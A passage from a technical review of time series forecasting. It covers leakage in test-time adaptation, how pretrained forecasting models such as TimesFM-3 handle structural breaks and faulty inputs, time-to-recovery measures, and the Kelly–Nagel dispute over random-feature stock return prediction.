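TAFAS's original scores benefit from information that arrives after the first forecast, although it does not train on future values. Suppose it forecasts the next 96 hours at the start of Monday and revises that forecast a day later. Its score for hours 25 to 96 then comes from a forecast made on Tuesday, while the frozen model's score comes from one made on Monday. By Tuesday, a forecaster could also rerun the frozen model with Monday's values in its window.

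Wang and colleagues found that, across several datasets and forecasters, the revised early forecast was generally worse than a fresh forecast that used the new values as inputs. They then repeated the tests under a stricter rule that allowed updates only from batches whose full horizon had passed when the forecast was due. The table gives squared errors on ETTh1.

| | Frozen | TAFAS, original timing | TAFAS, strict timing |
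|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear, 96 hours | 0.470 | 0.462 | 0.462 |
| DLinear, 720 hours | 0.712 | 0.682 | 0.693 |
| iTransformer, 96 hours | 0.448 | 0.440 | 0.442 |
| iTransformer, 720 hours | 0.701 | 0.659 | 0.676 |
| PatchTST, 720 hours | 0.711 | 0.682 | 0.681 |

The two timings give nearly the same result at 96 hours. At 720 hours, DLinear and iTransformer keep just over 60% of the original gain and PatchTST keeps all of it. Test-time adaptation therefore gives a real improvement on these data, usually of a few per cent.

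The timing of updates in *COSA* (Im and Kwon, 2026) is more doubtful. COSA corrects only the frozen model's output, using recently revealed true values. According to Wang and colleagues, it updates its correction after each batch, using that batch's full targets. With batches of 24 forecasts and a horizon of 96, those targets extend 119 steps past the batch's starting point. The next batch starts 24 steps after that point, so the update would already have used 95 of the 96 values covered by the next batch's first forecast. Wang and colleagues did not rerun COSA under the strict rule, so the size of any advantage from seeing these values early is unknown.

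Future values can also leak into the inputs before any model runs. Hewamalage and colleagues warn against smoothing or decomposing a whole series before splitting it into training and test data. A centred 25-step average, for example, includes the next 12 values. RevIN avoids this problem because it uses only the input window.

Wang and colleagues also report gains on exchange rates under the strict rule. At a horizon of 336 days, DLinear's error fell from 0.328 to 0.305 with TAFAS and to 0.299 with their own method. These gains are weaker evidence than the results on transformers, because the test period holds only about four separate stretches of 336 days and the comparison leaves out the forecast that repeats the last value. Wang and colleagues had to drop the 720-day horizon because the test data ended before the first full set of true values was available.

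### Keeping the update from fitting noise

An update that changes more weights can fit noise more easily. On the transformer data at a horizon of 720, TAFAS has about 3.7 million trainable weights, roughly 26 times as many as the DLinear model it corrects. PETSA, a later version, has about 110,000. Wang and colleagues' method, which adjusts individual frequencies, has about 11,500, yet it was best or second best in most of their tests. This suggests that most of the useful correction is simple.

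*Shift-Aware Test Time Adaptation and Benchmarking for Time-Series Forecasting* sets the update rate from recent forecast errors and from changes in the network's internal representation, so that the model learns faster when the data seem to have shifted. A burst of volatility also produces large errors, so the method risks taking large steps at the worst time. *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) makes the correction for each variable depend on the corrections for the others. Adding this to TAFAS, with DLinear as the forecaster, lowered the error by a further 4.49% on average but raised it from 0.394 to 0.414 at 720 steps on ETTh2.

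*Look Back, Correct Forward* (2026) records verified errors as soon as they arrive but waits for later results to learn how to correct for them. The other methods combine these two steps. The first step resembles intercept correction, which also brings the latest shock into the forecast, so a model has to learn the size of the correction from many past errors.

### Updating without true values on market data

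Some methods update a model before any true values arrive. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested two of them in *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series*. They trained a network on data from 2000 to 2016, then tested it on 2020 to 2025, predicting the daily direction of SPY and QQQ, two funds that track US share indices, and of the euro-dollar exchange rate. One method updated the network's running means and variances from recent inputs. The other took gradient steps that made the network's predictions more confident and more consistent under small distortions of the input. The table shows how often each version got the direction right.

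| | SPY | QQQ | EUR/USD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 50.4% | 50.3% | 51.6% |
| Refreshed means and variances | 49.8% | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| Gradient steps | 51.2% | 46.3% | 51.6% |

With about 1,500 test days, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so none of the gains is clearly more than luck. Accuracy on QQQ fell to 46.3%, nearly three standard errors below 50%. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to fitting local noise.

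They also compared the models by their daily forecast losses. On both share funds, the refreshed network did significantly better than the frozen one, and the network with gradient steps did significantly worse, even on SPY, where it had the highest accuracy. One likely reason is that the gradient steps make predictions more confident whether or not they are right, and a confident wrong prediction adds more to the loss. For the exchange rate, the sign of the reported test statistic contradicts the stated conclusion, so that result is best left aside.

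Having the true values would not have solved the problem. The market's direction is known after one day, the shortest possible delay. But it takes about 2,500 trading days, or ten years, to distinguish an accuracy of 52% from one of 50%, and for most of that time the model's owner could not know whether an update had helped.

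## Do models pretrained on very large collections cope with breaks?

Updating a model after a break means learning from a few noisy errors. A pretrained forecaster's weights instead stay fixed, and only the new values in its input window can change its forecasts. It could in principle have learned how series tend to continue after a jump, because it was trained on thousands of series that contain breaks, while a local model's own series usually contains few.

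### How these models work and which are strongest

A pretrained forecaster, also called a time series foundation model, is a large network trained once on a huge, mixed collection of series. Users then apply it zero-shot, meaning they give it the history of a new series and get a forecast without further training. It is an extreme case of a global model, and Dai and colleagues made their "category error" argument against models of this kind.

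Google released TimesFM-3, the strongest of them, on 31 August 2026. Jain and Sen (2026) report in *TimesFM-3* that it has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion time points. The network normalises each input series, cuts it into patches of 32 values and passes them through attention layers. Some layers relate each patch to earlier ones in the same series, while others relate several series at the same date. Blank patches represent the future values, and the network fills them all in at once. It predicts nine quantiles for each future step, from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

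*t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) compares the leading zero-shot models on the GIFT-Eval benchmark as of 22 September 2026. The table lists seven of them, with their MASE relative to a seasonal naive forecast.

| Model | Parameters | Relative MASE |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 331 million | 0.667 |
| Granite-PatchTST-FM | 385 million | 0.685 |
| t0-beta | 256 million | 0.687 |
| Toto-2.0, largest version | 2.45 billion | 0.696 |
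| TiRex-2 | 82.5 million | 0.697 |
| Chronos-2 | 119 million | 0.698 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 231 million | 0.705 |

All seven models score far better than AutoARIMA, which scores 1.074. Size explains little of their ranking, since the largest model ranks below one with a tenth as many parameters.

### TimesFM-3 on series from known processes

Benchmark scores do not show which kinds of series a model handles badly. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) therefore generated their own data from nine known processes. Four belong to the ARIMA family, one of them seasonal, and a fifth is a seasonal exponential smoothing process. The others are a level with a sudden jump, growth that levels off, demand that is zero on most dates, and an autoregression with changing volatility. They generated 200 series for each process at each of four history lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 values),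 or 7,200 series in total. All methods forecast 12 steps ahead.

The researchers fixed the processes, methods and five hypotheses before making any forecasts, but did not register the plan externally. They chose their main summary measure only after making the forecasts. It divides each method's average MASE by that of the best method for the same process and length.

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio |
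|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 |
| Average of three classical methods | 1.11 | 3.00 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 |

AutoARIMA's worst ratio, 2.22, comes from seasonal series with only 24 values, or two cycles of 12. The automatic procedure never chose a seasonal model from so little data, while the seasonal naive forecast repeated the previous cycle. Without the two-cycle cases, the worst ratio falls to 1.62. On seasonal ARIMA series with four or more cycles, AutoARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3, and even the seasonal naive forecast beat TimesFM-3.

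TimesFM-3 is therefore more a safe choice than a superior one. An ARIMA model given the right number of lags beat it in 15 of 16 cases on the ARIMA processes. Pretrained models in general are not as safe, with worst ratios of 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt, an earlier Amazon model.

### A jump in level inside the input

In the break process, the level starts at 100 and drifts slowly, with observation noise that has a standard deviation of 2. After 70% of the history, the level jumps by 20 points and does not return. This leaves about 7 values from the new level in a history of 24 values, and about 60 in a history of 200. A jump of ten standard deviations is easy to see on a chart, so the test is whether the forecast moves to the new level. The table gives MASE.

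| Length of history | 24 | 48 | 96 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat last value | 0.801 | 0.947 | 1.006 | 0.934 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 0.766 | 0.869 | 0.905 | 0.825 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.802 | 0.925 | 0.920 | 0.833 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.807 | 0.825 | 0.865 | 0.844 |

No method's forecasts returned to the old level. A forecast equal to the average of a 96-value window would have been about 14 points too low, giving a MASE above 5. TimesFM-3 was the most accurate method at 48 and 96 values, by 4% to 5%, and slightly less accurate than exponential smoothing at 24 and 200. These gaps are small, given that the individual scores have standard errors of 2% to 4%.

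The prediction intervals differ much more. An 80% interval should contain the outcome 80% of the time. The classical methods' intervals were far too wide, so they contained it 97% to 99.9% of the time. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and contained it 83% to 89% of the time. TimesFM-3 also had the best interval score, which rewards narrow intervals and penalises misses, at every length.

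Classical methods produce wide intervals because they estimate the size of future shocks from past errors. Take a model that treats the 48-value series as a random walk. The squared change between consecutive values averages about 8 without the jump, but the jump contributes 400 and raises the average to about 17. The model then assumes that shocks of this size add up, so its 80% interval twelve steps ahead extends about 18 points either side of the forecast, when about 4 would be enough. A network trained on many series with jumps can learn that noise seldom increases permanently after a jump.

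In a second design, Ebrahim and colleagues drew the parameters at random, with jumps of 3 to 15 standard deviations up or down. TimesFM-3's advantage over AutoARIMA was slightly larger when the jump came later in the history.

A single clean jump reasonably imitates the effect of a new tax or a change in how an agency defines a statistic. It is an easy case because real breaks often also change the volatility or trend, and because the training data for TimesFM-3 include artificial series that may contain similar level shifts. The test also does not cover conditional shifts, since the relationship between one value and the next stays the same.

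### Growth that levels off

The logistic series grow quickly at first and then flatten out near 200. TimesFM-3 forecast them well over 12 steps. When the horizon was extended to 48 steps, with 200 values of history, the series had already levelled off before the forecast began, but all three pretrained models tested forecast a fall.

| Method | Average forecast at step 48 | MASE over 48 steps |
|---|---|---|
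| Repeat last value | about 200 | 1.11 |
| AutoARIMA | not reported | 2.51 |
| Chronos-2 | 146 | 5.30 |
| TimesFM-3 | 128 | 8.37 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 98 | 12.22 |

Ebrahim and colleagues could not establish the cause. One clue is that all three forecasts moved towards the average of the window, which is only about 66 because most of its 200 values come from before the growth. A network would do this if it had learned that unusually high values tend to come back down. Here it made the networks worse than a rule with no parameters. Excluding the logistic series, AutoARIMA also had the smaller worst ratio at steps 25 to 48, at 1.41 against 1.80.

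### Traffic that switches between two states

Motorway traffic can change regime within minutes, from free flow to a jam. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three older pretrained models, Chronos-T5, Chronos-Bolt and Moirai 1.1, on traffic speeds recorded every five minutes in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. They kept sensors that often recorded congestion and sorted the forecast periods into three groups: free flow, where every speed was above 55 mph; congestion, where every speed was below 25 mph; and transitions, which were all other periods.

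For forecasts an hour ahead in the Bay Area, the average error was about 3 mph overall and about 11 mph in transitions. The models' 90% intervals were also too narrow in transitions. Chronos-Bolt's intervals contained the true speed only 55% of the time. On the Los Angeles data, Moirai had the best coverage in transitions, at 80%.

The large error is mostly unavoidable. If traffic is equally likely to be moving at 15 or 65 mph an hour from now, every forecast between those speeds has an expected absolute error of 25 mph. A lookup table based on the speeds that had followed the current speed in the past was also wrong by about 11 mph in Bay Area transitions.

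The narrow intervals are a more serious fault, because an interval can be wide enough to include both outcomes. The three models tended to centre their intervals between the two states, at speeds that traffic seldom holds for long. The lookup table's intervals contained the outcome 82% of the time in both cities. Its overall error was far higher than the networks' in Los Angeles but about the same in the Bay Area, at 3.11 mph against 3.04 to 3.09. Replacing some of each network's simulated outcomes with draws from the historical record raised Chronos-Bolt's coverage in Bay Area transitions from 55% to 71%, and made the networks' intervals 50% to 80% wider.

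The grouping exaggerates the problem, however, because it depends on what happened after the forecast. If a jam follows 5% of the time when traffic is moving at 60 mph, an interval from 50 to 70 mph could be right 95% of the time and still miss every jam. Sorting the results by outcome would then show zero coverage in jams, even though the interval works as intended. A fairer test would group forecasts by what was known when the model made them, such as the current speed and the time of day. The lookup table's 82% suggests that better intervals were possible, but the shortfall from 90% is not by itself a measure of failure.

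### A switch that repeats on schedule

Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 on an artificial series that alternately rises and falls by 1 per step, reversing after a fixed number of steps. They gave each model 200 values and had it forecast the next 200. Both models continued the pattern when the series reversed every 5 or 10 steps. TimesFM-2.5 began to deviate from the pattern when the series reversed every 25 steps, and Chronos-2 when it reversed every 50.

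At 50 steps the history contains only two full cycles, which could explain the failure. But both models continued a smooth wave from two cycles, so the sharp corners seem to make the pattern harder to continue, although the researchers measured the two patterns in different ways. The switch also follows a fixed schedule, unlike most structural breaks, which come at unpredictable dates and seldom reverse exactly.

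Jander and colleagues also conclude that both models overestimate persistence, meaning how strongly each value depends on the last. Part of their evidence is weak. They fitted an autoregression to each model's forecast path and got higher coefficients than the input's. But the best forecast for a series with a coefficient of 0.3 is almost exactly flat after a few steps, so the fitted coefficient depends on tiny fluctuations that barely affect accuracy.

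### Faults that change only the input

The most alarming results come from Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*. They took 21 forecasting models and six standard datasets of electricity, load and weather records, and inserted faults into the input windows. There were four kinds of fault, each at five levels of severity:

| Fault | What changes in the input | Typical rise in error for the pretrained models |
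|---|---|---|
| Brief shock | A spike or burst, shifted or stretched in time | 2% to 8% |
| Broken dependency | Related variables respond to a shock with the wrong timing or sign | 0% to 1% |
| Regime change with gaps | New trend, level and cycle, with missing values around the switch | 46,000% to 87,000% |
| Cascading sensor failure | One faulty sensor distorts the variables downstream of it | 4,900% to 10,200% |

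The three pretrained models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, had the highest average errors on faulty data, although TimesFM was the second most accurate model on clean data. The accuracy of two old recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU, hardly changed. Across all 21 models, those that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust (rank correlation −0.54). Zhao and colleagues suggest that pretrained models rely on the regular patterns they have learned to expect and cannot recover when those patterns disappear.

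The test design suggests another explanation, because the faults alter the history but the target is always the original, unaltered future. In the regime-change test, a series that had varied around 100 might climb to 150 by the end of the input, and the correct answer would still be around 100. A model that follows the new regime therefore scores much worse than one that ignores recent data. The naive forecast, which repeats the last input value, also failed, and its mean squared error rose from 1.2 to 129.5. If the data have the usual scaling to a standard deviation of 1, the last input value was typically about 11 standard deviations from the true future.

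The recurrent networks probably did well because their hidden units are bounded, which also makes such networks fail to follow a trend. They would be just as unresponsive to a lasting change.

The test is therefore realistic only when sensors go wrong and someone needs a forecast of the true quantity, and even then a simple check on the input would catch an error of this size. It is not a realistic test of structural breaks, which by definition continue into the future. The jump in the simulation study lasted, so the right response was to follow it, whereas here the right response is to disregard the change. A model that has only the input window often cannot distinguish the two cases, and no fixed response is right in both.

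Under either reading, the pretrained models' average errors on faulty data count against them. These errors were 153 to 166, higher than the naive forecast's 129.5, so the models seem to have extended the false trend and not just continued at the new level.

### Unit tests and outside information

*Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on 28 simple processes, such as straight lines, sine waves, exponential growth and random walks. The tests are the forecasting equivalent of unit tests in software, which check that small parts of a program work.

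All three models underestimated exponential growth. Their forecasts of trends and cycles also leaned towards the historical mean, scoring 0.69, 0.80 and 0.66 respectively on a measure where 0.5 means no such lean. Training Chronos-2 further on exponential series improved its forecasts of them by more than 50% on several measures, so the architecture can represent such growth.

This caution hurts forecasts of a noiseless exponential curve but often helps on real data, where exponential growth eventually stops. The logistic series show how wrong assumptions about when growth ends and what follows it lead to forecast errors.

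The more worrying failure is in using outside information. In one test, each model also received an exact copy of the target series shifted ahead in time, so it could read off the future values. On random walks, this reduced Chronos-2's error relative to repeating the last value only from 1.02 to 0.98. Many breaks have causes outside the series, and a model that barely uses a perfect early signal is unlikely to benefit from an imperfect one.

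They found a milder version of this on real data. Water in the Delaware River takes about 14 hours to travel between two gauges. Adding data from the upstream gauge cut the error of DLinear, which has 840 parameters, by 24%, from 8.82 to 6.69. It cut the error of Chronos-2, which is pretrained, by only 6%, from 7.16 to 6.74. Chronos-2 made poor use of the second gauge, but it started with a lower error, so the two models ended up almost equally accurate.

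Results are mixed for other models and other kinds of information. Meyer and colleagues found that inputs known in advance, such as planned promotions, improved the smaller t0 model's skill score by 6.3 percentage points over 30 tasks. But when Ebrahim and colleagues gave TimesFM-3 the month of the year, its error rose in seven of eight seasonal cases.

### How much data a local model needs to catch up

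A pretrained forecaster has its greatest advantage when a series is short, and a break in effect shortens a series. In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Jerome and Simon (2026) looked for the amount of training data at which simple methods overtake pretrained ones. They trained seasonal naive, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and gradient-boosted trees on between 2% and 100% of the training data from 30 datasets, and compared them with Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama. Including fine-tuned versions and three random seeds, they did 8,100 runs.

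On 16 datasets, the best pretrained model beat the simple methods at every amount of data. On six others, including exchange rates and US macroeconomic data, a simple method matched it with at most 5% of the data. On the remaining eight, simple methods needed at least 20% to match it. Four features of the data, including seasonal strength and noise, did not predict which group a dataset belonged to. Fine-tuning the pretrained models rarely helped and made some forecasts of short series up to 52% worse, which fits the earlier evidence that models updated on little data mostly learn noise.

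The study is weaker evidence about breaks than its size suggests. The researchers reduced each large collection, such as the M4 monthly series, to one series by averaging up to 200 of its members, and averaging smooths out the breaks in individual series. Each dataset contributes at most five test windows. The pretrained models also got the whole history as input even when the simple methods could train on only 2% of it. After a real break, both kinds of method have at most a few relevant values.

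### Overlap between training data and benchmarks

A pretrained model may score well on a public dataset because that dataset was in its training data. *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (Hyndman, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Marcel Meyer and three co-authors, who examined 401 datasets used with 22 pretrained models. Only 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data. According to Ebrahim and colleagues, the same study found that an overlap of 0.1% can change a percentage error by 8 to 29 points.

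Overlap can also be indirect. Suppose a model is trained on one country's electricity demand through 2020 and tested on a neighbouring country's demand in the same year. The training data don't include the test series, but they do include the pandemic's effect on demand. Hyndman warns that such shared shocks make comparisons on historical data a poor guide to performance on new data. The problem is worst for breaks. No forecaster could predict the fall in demand from the series' past alone, so even a little information about the shared shock helps a great deal on those dates.

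Developers try to prevent overlap between training and test data. The GIFT-Eval collection that TimesFM-3 trained on excludes the benchmark's test datasets, but excluding whole datasets does not remove shocks that affect both the training and test data. Test series generated for the evaluation avoid this problem because they did not exist beforehand, but they are simpler than real ones.

The other solution is to test on data from after the training period. Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 101 monthly US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, using the previous 240 months as input. The documented real-world training data for TimesFM-3 end in November 2023. AutoARIMA had the lowest average MASE, at 0.540, compared with 0.607 for TimesFM-3, but the difference was not statistically significant. The medians were closer, at 0.411 for AutoARIMA and 0.426 for TimesFM-3. TimesFM-3 had large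 errors on a few series where it extended a recent movement much too far, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates. Its predecessors responded similarly to false trends in the fault tests, but the data here were real.

### Why averages hide failures after breaks

Suppose 2% of test dates follow a break. Model A has an error of 1.00 on ordinary dates and 4 after breaks, and model B has 1.05 and 2. Model A's average error is 1.06 and model B's is about 1.07, so A ranks first even though its errors after breaks are twice as large as B's.

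Poor results on a few tasks are even harder to see in GIFT-Eval's overall score, because it is a geometric mean over 97 tasks. Doubling a model's error on one task raises its score by only 0.7%. TimesFM-3 leads the next model by 2.7%, so it would still be first if its error doubled on three of the tasks.

### Time to recovery

A more informative measure is time to recovery, which is the number of observations after a break that a forecaster needs before its error is back to near the lowest possible level. If $E_k$ is the average error of forecasts made $k$ observations after the break, $E^*$ is the error of a forecaster who knows the new process, and $c$ is an agreed margin, then

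$$R=\min\{k: E_k\le(1+c)\,E^*\}$$

Take the autoregression with a coefficient of 0.8 and shocks with a variance of 1, whose mean moves from 100 to 110. With a margin of 20% on the squared one-step error, three simple forecasters give very different results:

| Forecaster | Time to recovery | Extra error long after the break |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression that keeps the old mean | never | 400% |
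| Autoregression with the mean of the last 50 values | 44 steps | 2% |
| Repeat last value | 9 steps | 11% |

The last column is needed because the forecaster that recovers fastest is not the most accurate in calm periods. The margin also matters, since at 10% the last-value forecast would never count as recovered.

$E^*$ is unknown on real data. A model fitted later to data from after the break gives a better reference than the error before the break, which is misleading if the break also changed the volatility. The errors also have to be averaged over many similar breaks, because a single squared error is mostly noise.

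The simulation study allows a rough estimate of how far TimesFM-3 falls short of a forecaster who knew when the jump happened. The parameters of the break process imply that such a forecaster would have a MASE of about 0.68 with 24 values of history, 0.77 with 48 and 0.82 with 96. The table shows how far above these values each method was.

| Values since the jump | About 7 | About 14 | About 29 |
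|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 19% | 7% | 5% |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 13% | 13% | 10% |
| AutoARIMA | 18% | 20% | 12% |

With a 10% margin, TimesFM-3 takes between 7 and 14 observations after the jump to recover, and AutoARIMA takes more than 29. These figures are approximate because the total length of the history also differs between the columns and sampling error is a few percentage points.

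Recovery from a conditional shift should take longer. A network needs perhaps 10 to 20 new values to detect that a coefficient has moved from 0.8 to −0.2, and it must then give less weight to the older values that still fill most of its window.

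## Can large models learn weak signals in stock returns?

A pretrained forecaster learns from millions of other series, but the return on the whole stock market is a single series. Any pattern in it is probably so weak that learning it would take decades of data. Yet Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, reported a profitable forecasting rule from a model with 12,000 coefficients trained on 12 months of data. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024 and started a dispute about whether such a model learns anything from its data.

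### Twelve months of data and 12,000 coefficients

The target is the US stock market's monthly return above the short-term interest rate, from 1926 to 2020, divided by its recent volatility. The inputs are 14 standard predictors, such as the dividend yield, inflation and credit spreads, plus the previous month's market return.

Kelly and colleagues expand these 15 numbers into thousands of random features. For each pair of features, the computer draws 15 random weights $\omega_i$, uses them to add up the predictors $G_t$, and takes the sine and cosine of the result:

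$$S_{i,t}=\bigl[\sin(2\,\omega_i'G_t),\ \cos(2\,\omega_i'G_t)\bigr]$$

The model is a two-layer neural network. The first layer's weights are random and never change, so training only has to find one coefficient for each feature. Drawing 6,000 sets of weights gives 12,000 features. The network can represent curved relationships and interactions, such as an effect of inflation that depends on the level of interest rates.

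Ridge regression chooses the coefficients $\beta$ by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\bigl(R_{t+1}-S_t'\beta\bigr)^2+z\sum_i\beta_i^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of months in the training window and $z$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single feature with a variance of 1, the penalty divides the least-squares coefficient by $1+z$. It has much less effect on many features that move together. With 12,000 identical features, $z=1{,}000$ would shrink their combined effect by only about 8%.

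Kelly and colleagues refit the model every month on the latest 12, 60 or 120 months of data and invest in the market in proportion to the forecast. Because the features are random, they repeat the procedure 1,000 times and average the performance statistics.

### Why adding coefficients can reduce the error

A regression with 12 coefficients can fit 12 months of training data exactly, but it usually forecasts very badly because the exact fit requires huge coefficients. With more coefficients than months, many solutions fit exactly. Ridge regression with a penalty close to zero picks the one with the smallest coefficients.

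Suppose the only training example is a return of 2 in a month when every feature equalled 1. With one feature, the coefficient has to be 2. With 100 features, each coefficient can be 0.02. If the next month's features are unrelated to the first month's, say +1 or −1 at random, the forecast from 100 features is typically about 0.2 in size, compared with 2 for the forecast from one feature. The extra features have shrunk the forecast without any explicit penalty.

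The table shows a simple case in which the features are independent, have equal variance, and contribute equally to a fixed amount of predictability. It assumes a large sample and almost no penalty.

| Features per observation | 1.1 | 2 | 11 | 101 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error added by noise, as a share of the noise variance | 1,000% | 100% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of the true pattern recovered | 91% | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

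The first row is the same if the features have no relationship with returns. So even when there is nothing to learn, forecasts improve as the number of parameters grows beyond the number of observations, because they approach zero.

Kelly and colleagues argue for large models by assuming instead that nobody knows the true relationship between the predictors and returns, so a small model misses most of it and every added feature captures a little more. In their theory, once the features outnumber the observations, this gain exactly offsets the extra shrinkage, so the average profit of a rule with almost no penalty stays flat while its volatility falls. With the best penalty, both R² and the Sharpe ratio rise with every feature added. They conclude that forecasters should use the largest model they can compute. The theory also assumes that predictability is spread evenly over the features and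 that the relationship never changes.

### Results and the meaning of a negative R²

The table compares the random-feature model with a linear model of the 15 predictors. The information ratio is the Sharpe ratio of the part of a strategy's return that market exposure does not explain. Both ratios are annual.

| Window and model | Penalty | R² | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
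| 12 months, linear | almost none | below −100% | −0.11 | −0.16 |
| 12 months, linear | 1,000 | −3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 12 months, random features | 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 60 months, linear | 1,000 | −0.5% | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 60 months, random features | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 120 months, linear | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 120 months, random features | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.41 | 0.24 |

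The information ratios of the random-feature model have t-statistics between 2.2 and 2.9. The model also reduced its market position before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period. But at 12 months, a heavily penalised linear model earned almost the same Sharpe ratio, so the 12,000 features added little by that measure. The random-feature model still had an information ratio of 0.26 relative to the linear one.

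Kelly (2025) reports in a set of slides, *The Virtue of Complexity*, that Sharpe ratios also rise with model size for foreign shares, bonds, commodities and currencies.

The linear model's R² of −3.8% alongside a Sharpe ratio of 0.46 looks like a contradiction, but the two measures reward different things. If $\pi_t$ is both the forecast and the position, and R² compares the forecast with a forecast of zero, then

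$$R^2=\frac{2\,E[\pi_t R_{t+1}]-E[\pi_t^2]}{E[R_{t+1}^2]}$$

The first term in the numerator is twice the average profit, and the second penalises large forecasts whether or not they make money. Suppose the market's average return is zero and the best possible forecast explains 0.5% of the monthly variation.

| Forecast | R² | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.5% | 0.24 |
| Best possible, times three | −1.5% | 0.24 |
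| Best possible, plus noise with four times its variance | −1.5% | 0.11 |

Tripling every position in a trading rule triples both the average profit and the volatility, so the Sharpe ratio doesn't change. Random noise in the forecast reduces the Sharpe ratio, but the rule still makes money on average. A negative R² therefore doesn't rule out a useful trading rule. But a positive Sharpe ratio doesn't show that a model has learned anything from its predictors, because the market has risen on average and a rule that always buys also has a positive Sharpe ratio.

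### How similarity turns into recency

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that the model earns its profits without learning from the predictors. When features outnumber observations, the forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in the training window. The weight on each return depends on how closely the predictors at that time resemble today's. With thousands of random features, the similarity between months $t$ and $s$ is close to

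$$k(G_t,G_s)=\exp\!\bigl(-2\,\lVert G_t-G_s\rVert^2\bigr)$$

where the double bars denote the distance between the two sets of predictors. Identical months have a similarity of 1, and very different months have a similarity near 0.

Most of the predictors move slowly, so the most similar months in a short window are usually the latest ones. Suppose the squared distance between two months' predictors grows by 0.1 for every month between them in calm periods and by 0.5 in volatile ones. Suppose also that the last three returns, from latest to earliest, were 3%, 1% and −2%.

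| | Latest return, 3% | One month earlier, 1% | Two months earlier, −2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, calm period | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Similarity, volatile period | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

With a strong penalty, the weights are nearly proportional to these similarities. If the forecast is a tenth of the weighted sum, it is about 0.20% in the calm period and 0.11% in the volatile one. With no penalty, the forecast in this example uses only the latest return, with a weight of 0.82 in the calm period and 0.37 in the volatile one. Either way, the model follows a momentum rule scaled by volatility, buying after recent gains and taking smaller positions when the predictors are volatile.

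As in every ridge regression, the weights depend only on the predictors, not on the returns, so this does not by itself show that the model learns nothing. With 50 years of data, the method could learn sensibly by finding months from decades ago with a similar dividend yield and averaging the returns that followed them. With 12 months of data, there are no such distant months to find.

Nagel replaced the model with a rule that needs no training:

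$$\pi_t=\frac{0.05}{\hat\sigma_x^2}\sum_{k=0}^{11}\frac{12-k}{78}\,R_{t-k}$$

The weights fall linearly from 15% on the latest return to about 1% on the oldest, and $\hat\sigma_x^2$ is the average variance of the 15 predictors over the past year. This rule had an information ratio of 0.39, against 0.26 for the random features. Nagel did not divide returns by past volatility, because that can create slight artificial predictability. Controlling for the simple rule as well as the market reduced the random-feature strategy's extra return by about two thirds and its t-statistic to 0.9. The remaining third could be chance or a small learned effect.

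Kelly and colleagues had considered a related explanation, ordinary 12-month momentum, and reported that their strategy earned significant returns beyond it. They also reported that the most useful predictors were the fastest-moving ones, including last month's market return. Nagel's rule differs from ordinary momentum by scaling its positions with the volatility of the predictors.

### Tests that separate learning from recency

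Nagel ran two experiments on altered data. In the first, he added an artificial component to market returns that made gains tend to reverse. In the second, he kept the real returns but rebuilt the predictors with the signs of their monthly surprises flipped at random. The rebuilt predictors were as persistent and as volatile as the originals at each date, but had lost much of their information about returns. The table gives information ratios relative to the market, with t-statistics in brackets.

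| Data | Random features | Simple momentum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26 (2.4) | 0.39 (3.7) |
| Returns that reverse | −0.19 (−1.8) | −0.43 (−4.1) |
| Predictors with random signs | 0.23 (2.2) | 0.39 (3.7) |

Removing the information barely hurt the model's performance, which suggests that the model had made little use of it. In the reversal experiment, the model kept buying after gains and lost money. Any method would have found it very hard to learn the reversal from 12 months of data. If monthly market returns have a standard deviation of about 5%, the artificial pattern explains roughly 4% of the variation and takes about 100 months to detect. But a cautious learner would have made small, mostly random bets and roughly broken even, while a built-in momentum rule would have lost money, as the model did.

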